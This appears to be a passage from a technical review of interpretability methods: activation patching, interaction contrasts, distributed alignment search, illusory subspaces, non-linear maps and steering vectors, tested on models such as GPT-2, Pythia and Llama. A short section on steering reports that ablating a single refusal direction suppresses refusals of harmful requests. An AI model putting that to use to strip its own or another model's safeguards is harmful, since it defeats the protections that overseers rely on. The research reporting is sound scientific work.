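This evidence is limited because Kadu and colleagues had already inspected the runs before settling on the analysis, and because many runs share a prompt. When they grouped the runs by model, task and prompt, every run passed the tenfold mark in 28 of 38 groups. They also found that comparing single-site with joint patching can mislead if the two designs cover different ranges. Their single-site patches moved activations part of the way to the replacement value and also beyond it, while their first joint patches always used the replacement value itself. With these ranges, joint patching appeared worse at detecting some cubic difference in 105 runs. After they matched the ranges, this happened in only 9.

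A high ratio means that joint patching would reveal an interaction more clearly if the model had one. Determining whether the model has one requires the outputs.

### The four-point contrast

Write *Y*(*u*, *v*) for the output when the researcher sets A to *u* and B to *v*, and let 0 stand for a site's own clean value. The test that Kadu and colleagues propose is

*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

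The first two terms give the effect of patching B after A has changed. The last two subtract the effect of the same patch while A is clean. If B's effect is the same in both cases, *T* is zero. In the example above, changing B from 3 to 6 raises the output by 3 when A is clean. After A has changed to 2, the same change to B raises the output by 3 under H1 and by 6 under H2, so *T* is 0 under H1 and 3 under H2. Ordinary patching measures neither *Y*(*u*, *v*) nor *Y*(*u*, 0), because the model recomputes B whenever A changes. Measuring them takes two more passes through the model for each tested state.

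Kadu and colleagues ran the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with S-Inhibition heads as A and Name Movers as B. They paired each of four S-Inhibition heads with each of three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 runs were usable. Each run covered 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the contrast's root mean square was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest contrast for a single state in a run was typically 17.4% of that effect.

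They then registered two limits on the typical contrast and repeated the test on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. The contrast had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range over which patching the Name Mover moved the output. All eight templates met both limits. The limits were fairly lenient, since the researchers chose them after the first analysis had found a median contrast of only 0.007 logits. The range in that analysis was also about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range is roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

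The comparison with control heads remains unresolved. The controls were four early heads with no known role in the task, paired with the same Name Movers. The contrast exceeded ten times the numerical noise in all 281 usable runs for the circuit's own pairs, but in only 111 of 268 for the control pairs. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still class the result as exploratory.

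The test also leaves out the main way these heads are supposed to interact, because the researchers fixed the Name Mover's output instead of letting the S-Inhibition heads influence it. The small contrast means the two outputs, once fixed, contribute almost independently to the answer.

Single-site data could not have predicted even this simple result. A cubic function fitted to those data predicted the contrast with a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero every time gave an error of 0.010.

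### Large interactions in the same circuit

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, used the same four-term contrast on the same circuit and found much larger interactions. Their two sites were a single component and the rest of the model, so the contrast equals the effect of noising the component minus the effect of denoising it. For one Name Mover, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the denoising effect.

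The two findings are compatible because Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and kept the rest of the prompt's computation in place, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the prompt, which can alter every other head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the interaction is limited by how far the component's output moves, how far the rest of the model moves, and how curved the later computation is between those states. Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically on a task where the paired prompts differ by one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). On indirect object identification, where the corrupt prompt has three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509.

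Interactions between groups of heads also complicate faithfulness scores. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced, so no single number describes what those heads contribute.

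### Stating the assumptions

Reusing a patching effect elsewhere in a circuit thus depends on an assumption that researchers seldom spell out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to state such identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. For activation patching they list three:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
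- The patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The metric reflects the causal property of interest.

A large patching effect does not establish any of them, because the effect could have come through a dormant pathway. As Lin and Liu write, "Validation is not identification." They propose following econometrics, where authors state the conditions under which they can claim a causal effect. Authors would state in the abstract whether they claim causation and, if so, by what strategy. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, test them or say what finding would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

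Their evidence that papers neglect this is mixed. In an audit of ten papers, none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. A paper without such a section may also still have tested the assumptions. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test bears directly on the first of the three.

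Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory checklists. Kadu and colleagues' checklist is more specific to patching. They ask researchers to declare the class of hypotheses before using outputs to adjust it, record internal states along with outputs, and run the four-point contrast before claiming that an effect carries over.

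### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Better-designed patches can rule out more hypotheses, but they may still leave several explanations possible. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a logic circuit in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 combinations. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, a number that depends on how flexible a mapping the researcher allows. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and in a network trained on images of handwritten digits they found 3,209 circuits.

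These networks are tiny, and a language model might have fewer alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher might report as sufficient for an answer. It also found that sufficient groups were not always unique. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

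Two different circuits need not be two different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". Separate searches on common and rare tokens found circuits with different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

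Repeated searches on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the models where removing components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. The researchers did not look for specialisation at individual token positions or inside components, where it might still exist.

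The alternatives in the XOR network are more troubling, because they include different algorithms as well as different wiring.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers should not expect a single correct way to divide up a network. In neuroscience, a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and, in another, something to explain through the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models with different purposes. On this view, a good way of dividing up a network helps researchers understand it, predict it and intervene in it.

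Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, similarly judge an account of a network by how well it lets them control the network's behaviour through interventions. Their example is the function *x* − *x* + *x*, which returns its input. It is correct to say that the first *x* passes the input through while the other two terms cancel, and also correct to say that the last *x* does so while the first two cancel. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique, and trace this pragmatic view to the philosophers of science Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein as well as to Wu and colleagues.

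The reply is less reassuring when someone has to act on one particular explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers circuit evidence that a company files with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and concludes that the evidence is not robust to these changes.

Pluralism also does not cover explanations that contradict each other about what the network would do. H1 and H2 fit every single-site patch equally well but predict different outputs when both sites change, so they are not two levels of description of the same thing. At most one of them can be right, and one joint patch would be enough to rule out the other.

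## Patching a learned subspace

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down the steps the network might carry out, matches each variable in those steps to a part of the network, and swaps the contents of that part between two inputs. If the match is right, the output changes as it would if the variable changed in the algorithm.

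### Matching variables to parts of a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a tiny network that computes AND. The obvious algorithm stores the first input as V1 and the second as V2, then combines them. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden units:

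h1 = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
h2 = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

It answers "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive, which happens only when both inputs are true.

Suppose h1 holds V1 and h2 holds V2. Take (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source input. In the algorithm, replacing the base's V1 with the source's gives "true and true", so the output becomes true. In the network, the same replacement combines h1 from the source run, which is 0.60, with h2 from the base run, which is 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network still outputs false, and the proposed match fails.

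Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A score of 1 means every swap tested had the same effect in both. For a yes-or-no answer, guessing gives about 0.5. Rival algorithms scored 1 on this test in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues.

In the AND network, the algorithm is correct, but its variables are matched to the wrong parts of the network. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. Rotating the hidden vector back makes its coordinates the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives units of 0.60 and 1.28 and a total of 0.08, so the network outputs true. In these coordinates, every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts.

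### Learning where to swap

Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance. Feucht and colleagues used probes to choose which part of an activation to change in their work on month arithmetic. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the part from the effects of the swaps themselves:

1. Choose an algorithm, a site in the network and a number of dimensions for each variable.
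2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the right answer after each swap.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed. Rotate the activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish its run. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's answers move towards the algorithm's.
4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on new inputs.

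The replacement formula is

h_new = R⁻¹(P_keep R h_base + P_swap R h_source)

where R is the rotation, P_keep selects the coordinates that stay as they were in the base run, and P_swap selects those that come from the source run. For a single direction v of length 1, this reduces to

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Here v·h is the activation's position along v. The patch moves the base activation to the source's position along v and leaves its components orthogonal to v unchanged. The resulting vector may be one that no input would produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. A later variant, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

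Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is true if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). The natural algorithm tests each pair for equality and then compares the results. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found a perfect match to this algorithm in the first layer. Matching the algorithm's variables to whole neurons instead scored at most 0.73. By the third layer, DAS scored no better than chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

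A subspace can match a variable perfectly even when the variable misdescribes what the subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues also trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then trained a second rotation within that subspace, which split it almost perfectly into separate parts for the two words. The model had stored the words there rather than the relation between them. The equality variable in the first experiment did not split this way.

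Another check was to run DAS on untrained networks that did the equality task no better than chance. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A large enough random network therefore contains structure that the search can exploit.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can also happen in a trained network. In a version of the paper's example, an input *x* sets three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is the first unit plus twice the second, so it is always *x*.

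Makelov and colleagues would call the second unit dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. The third unit varies with the input but is causally disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it.

Now patch from a run on *x*′ into a run on *x* along the direction (0, 1, 1), which becomes v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 when scaled to length 1. The two activations lie at *x*′/√2 and *x*/√2 along v, so the patch adds

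((*x*′ − *x*)/√2) × (0, 1, 1)/√2 = (0, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2)

The units become (*x*, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, (*x*′ + *x*)/2), and the output is

*x* + 2 × (*x*′ − *x*)/2 = *x*′

With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, for example, the patch changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 3) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching the first unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged, even though it is the only one that normally carries the signal to the output. The third unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the second turns that difference into a change in the output. Patching either of these two units alone would not change the output.

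### Names and facts in GPT-2

The MLP layers of a transformer have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each one expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, then reduces them to 768 again. At least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the layer 8 MLP on the indirect-object task. This MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads, which produce a position signal, and the Name Movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after the MLP. They then patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the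 model answer with the repeated name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and templates that were absent from the prompts used to train DAS.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
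| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – only the part the Name Movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A 100% fall in the logit difference means that the two names have equal logits on average. Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction inside it nearly halved the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Removing the disconnected part of the residual-stream direction made little difference. "Disconnected" is only approximate in the residual stream, because every direction there can be read by some later component. The researchers therefore counted directions as disconnected if they didn't affect where the three Name Movers attend.

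Other evidence also favours the direction in the residual stream. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and it lies close to the direction that most affects which name the Name Movers attend to (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors). Everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through the residual stream, so nothing can bypass the patch. In the MLP, by contrast, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

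They expect the same problem in any MLP layer that lies between two components when one passes a signal to the other through the residual stream. The MLP receives this signal even if it has no role in the task. Its hidden layer will usually contain a disconnected direction that varies with the signal and a dormant direction that could reproduce the signal's effect.

For factual recall, Makelov et al. (2023) trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along these directions could, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP layer's output, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

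Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate them. This may be because an edit can create a new route to an answer whether or not the layer stored the original fact. ROME makes a rank-one change to an MLP's output weights, which adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by an amount that depends on the hidden activation. Makelov and colleagues proved that any patch along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations has an equivalent rank-one edit at the patched token. They also found that an intervention on one direction closely approximates ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35, but only if it includes the disconnected part of that direction, which has no effect on the MLP's output.

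### Whether these are illusions

Wu and colleagues accept that such patches exist but reject the word "illusion". Activations vary in many directions as the input changes, and some of that variation can lie in directions that later weights map to zero. Even a patch based on a good explanation may therefore lose much of its effect when a researcher removes its component in those directions.

They demonstrate this with the three-unit network, where the first unit clearly carries the signal. The output responds only to movement along (1, 2, 0), so the part of the first unit's direction that can affect the output is (0.2, 0.4, 0). Patching along this shortened vector from *x*′ = 5 into *x* = 1 raises the output only to 1.8. The first unit's direction therefore keeps 20% of its effect, and by the same calculation the suspicious direction (0, 1, 1) keeps 40%.

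However, these figures depend on leaving the vector short, whereas Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length 1 before patching. In the toy network, rescaling restores the full effect for both the honest and the suspicious direction, because only one direction reaches the output. Neither version of the test identifies the honest direction here, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot define an illusion. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions can affect the output.

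Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In an earlier study of Alpaca, they found accuracies of around 85%. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference by moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the model's behaviour. But GPT-2 is usually far more confident on this task, so halving the logit difference is a much larger change than in their example. Makelov and colleagues add that several components contribute to the position signal, and three with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer.

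The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. A direction trained on one pair of facts only has to support the algorithm "return the source's answer", and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other pair. The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) partly accepts this, describing the effect as strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

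The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel each other out, so that patching one of them only upsets the balance. They consider this unlikely because they found such directions even with random weights, and because the cancellation would have to be nearly perfect in successive MLP layers. They also acknowledge that they treat heads and MLP layers as natural units. In the toy network, a different choice of coordinates makes the suspect direction the genuine one.

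The two groups largely agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced the signal mainly to that layer's attention heads, although no single head was enough.

Their methods suggest several controls that both sides could accept:

- Train the subspace on many examples and test it on new names and wordings.
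- Report how many answers change as well as the change in logit difference.
- Compare the subspace with the whole component that contains it.
- Trace which components write to the subspace and which read from it.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream.

### Allowing any map

A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. If a model stores some variables in a more complicated form, a researcher may want a more flexible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, except that it must be reversible, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof rests on these assumptions:

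- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can recover whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. A swap typically creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map can assign that combination to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

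They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the equality task, linear maps reproduced Geiger and colleagues' pattern, with accuracy falling sharply by the third layer. But a non-linear map, a small reversible neural network, was almost perfectly accurate in all three layers. The evidence that the equality variables are present early in the network and lost later therefore depended on the choice of map. In untrained networks, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy.

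Sutter and colleagues tested one algorithm that stores only the first object and does everything else in the final step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map they tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

They also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm they tested for records which of two orders the names appear in and picks the answer accordingly. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so the map itself must have supplied much of the computation. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the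 algorithm to it nearly perfectly from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss variables the model uses, but we learn nothing about the model when an unrestricted map succeeds. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a complex probe can learn to do a task on its own instead of reading the answer from the network. They never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

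### What restrictions buy

A map that acts as a lookup table is much less useful on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names not used in training, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on inputs outside the training set. Wu and colleagues had also asked for tests on new inputs. Passing such a test does not rule out a dormant pathway, however, since the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found kept its effect with new names and templates.

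A linear map cannot do arbitrary computation of its own, but it may miss variables that the model represents non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Linearity is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the Pythia experiments gave some reason for caution even with linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

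Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can also connect features that the model keeps separate. They trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of its verb, so that "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". English has no such rule, and there is no reason for a model to have learned one. But Pythia-1B has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that shifts the verb between singular and plural. Rotations linked the two directions only weakly, but the link became strong when the researchers also allowed the map to stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

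They proved that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. The two directions can be unrelated in the model's normal computation. Rotations can produce the same result under stricter conditions.

Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation of a language model, so finding it does little harm. The second case is a variable that researchers had expected to find, the carry in addition. One way to add 27 and 64 is to add the ones digits, carry one, and then add the tens digits. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so replacing the carry variable in the first sum with the one from this sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using rotations could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map did.

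Sutter and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found to test whether the model uses it. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. They also moved activations to different points in the subspace and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the subspace, but moving activations changed the answer by ten only along the other diagonal. In the same test on subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that changed the output.

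Wu and colleagues' defence does not easily apply to this case. Parasite features do not depend on directions that later weights ignore, and the direction that separates the inputs may even contain information that the model uses for something else. The objection is that the map joined two unrelated directions. However, Sutter and colleagues define "unrelated" only informally and acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage from deleting the subspace. Llama may also have a genuine carry variable in a non-linear form that their map could not find.

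## Steering: control of the output and claims about representation

A patch takes its replacement values from another run, so the model has produced those values at least once. A steered activation may not match any the model has produced, so the fact that adding a vector makes the output more honest is not enough to show that the vector is how the model represents honesty.

### Making a vector from two averages

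The most common recipe is difference of means. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations at one site over each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

The model then runs with h + αv in place of h. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) makes a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (2, −1). Adding v to a typical harmless activation gives (3, 1), and the model tends to refuse a request it would normally answer. Subtracting v from a harmful activation has the opposite effect. Because v includes every average difference between the two sets, it may reflect topic and tone as well as whatever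 leads to refusal.

Researchers often pair adding a steering vector v with ablating it, which removes the component of the activation h along v. If v has length 1, ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) treats addition as a test of whether v is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablation as evidence on whether it is necessary. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding a single direction induces refusal and ablating it suppresses refusal.

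### What a working vector establishes

Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a "control handle". The experiment shows that the model's outputs shift with α on the prompts tested. Saying that the model represents honesty also implies that v corresponds to a variable the model computes and uses to reach its answer. To support that stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the effect transfers to other inputs, is specific to a limited subspace and, ideally, combines correctly with the model's other computations.

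A direction that controls refusals in one setting may not control them in another, so transfer needs testing. Wang, Miehling and colleagues suppressed refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by ablating one direction. That direction did not fully account for refusals when the prompt told the model to turn down every request. Even five-dimensional subspaces built from refusals of harmless questions did not reliably control these instructed refusals.

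Steering vectors can also lack specificity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarities are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are almost orthogonal. Yet steering with any of them moves the model along the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, so a vector derived from one kind of refusal does not control only that kind.

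Correct combination is the most demanding of the three. Suppose one vector makes a model name the capital of whatever country the prompt mentions, and a second intervention changes the country from France to Japan. If both act on variables the model uses, applying them together should produce "Tokyo". The conditions under which steering vectors add up in this way are an open research question, according to Joshi and colleagues.

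### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether function vectors made with one wording of a task also work with other wordings. Function vectors make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or capitals. Each is the average activation on inputs preceded by worked examples minus the average on inputs without them. The test covered 12 tasks with eight wordings each, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most working vectors transferred well. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors scored 0.738 with the wording used to make them and 0.744 with other wordings. Scores for English-to-Spanish vectors fell from 0.833 to 0.656.

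Nadaf also looked for the answers inside the model with the logit lens. This method takes an activation from an intermediate layer and converts it directly into token scores, as if no layers remained. An answer counted as readable if, at the best layer, the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of examples. Steering counted as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Nadaf had expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but steering failed. The opposite was more common among the 72 combinations of task and model:

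| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read it | 10 | 1 |

For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens never exceeded 0.056. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 0.960 and 0.047. Steering improved on the baseline, which used no examples and no steering, by an average of 0.25 to 0.41, depending on the model. It worked best on tasks where the baseline was high, so Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities.

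The vectors are also hard to read. When Nadaf converted them into token scores, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% were correct answers to the task. The same vector has to work for both France and Japan, so it could hardly contain the answer for either. Nadaf interprets it as an instruction that later layers carry out, which would also explain why steering works best in early layers and answers become readable only in late ones.

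The size of the mismatch is less certain. The main comparison applies the lens to unsteered runs without examples, in which the model may not be attempting the task. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and in the base Llama model it still gave the right capital for at most 7.8% of examples. This is odd, because at the last layer the lens should give nearly the model's own next-token prediction. Scoring may partly explain the low figure, since a steered answer was correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas a lens reading counted only if it gave the right token immediately.

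Nadaf also tried a stronger method, training small non-linear probes, and recovered information about the answer in five of the ten cases. To rule out success from memorising or from guessing common answers, Nadaf compared these probes with ones trained on shuffled answers. In the other five cases, none of the methods Nadaf tried could recover information about the answer.

### Readable information that steering does not exploit

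Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a mismatch in the other direction. They gave two models 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through thousands of labelled concepts, flagged 51 (35%).

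A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. This is the probability that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed cases. The table gives the best result for each, except that the first row leaves out a variant that corrected two more:

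| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Raising hazard features found by a sparse autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Adding a "truthfulness" vector at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run at this strength |

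A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only some of which are active at once. The last two methods both steer with difference-of-means vectors, which point from missed hazards to detected ones. At a tenth of the strength in the table, the truthfulness vector corrected five cases and lost five, about the same as a random direction (seven and seven). At half the strength in the table, it had a net gain of ten cases, while a random direction had a net loss of six. Strong steering therefore had an effect specific to the vector, but it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

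Basu and colleagues describe the difference between 98% and 45% as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the two numbers measure different things: the 98% is an AUROC, which measures ranking, while the 45% depends on the model's decision threshold. The 45% also came from a keyword search of the model's replies, and a refined search raised it to 73%.

The probe may also have relied on cues other than medical danger, such as the source of each case. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that identified only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the lowest layer tested, before the model had done much processing. The activations clearly contain information that predicts the label, but this is weak evidence that the model computes which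 patients are in danger.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Steering can fail to show that a model uses the information a probe reads, even when it does. In the hazard study, the probe averaged activations over every token of the input, while the two vectors changed activations only at the last token. If later layers take the relevant information from earlier positions, this intervention leaves most of it unchanged. Steering can also fail because the strength is wrong, later layers compensate, or the direction that best separates the cases is not the one later layers respond to.

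*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) checks steering against prompting in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The model could evidently imitate them, but the steering vectors failed to make it do so.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that the result of steering can depend on how the vector is applied. They tested whether models followed formatting instructions that the prompt left out. In Phi-3-mini, adding a single vector equally at every token of the reply gave 11.6% compliance, no better than the 11.9% without steering. When they used a small function of the activation to vary the strength at each token, one direction at one layer raised compliance to 62.8%, close to the 72.5% from stating the instruction in the prompt. A researcher who had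 tried only constant strength might have concluded that no single direction could control the formatting.

### Different vectors with the same effect

When steering with one vector succeeds, many other vectors might have succeeded too. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers (a, b, c), and the model's score for refusing is 2a + b. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the score by 2, and so does adding (0, 2, 0), (1, 0, 5) or (1, 0, −5). The last two point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.92), but they differ only in c, which doesn't affect the score. If only a varies on ordinary inputs, (0, 2, 0) works through a dormant pathway like the one Makelov and colleagues described. We can't tell from the change in the score which of these vectors matches what the model does by itself.

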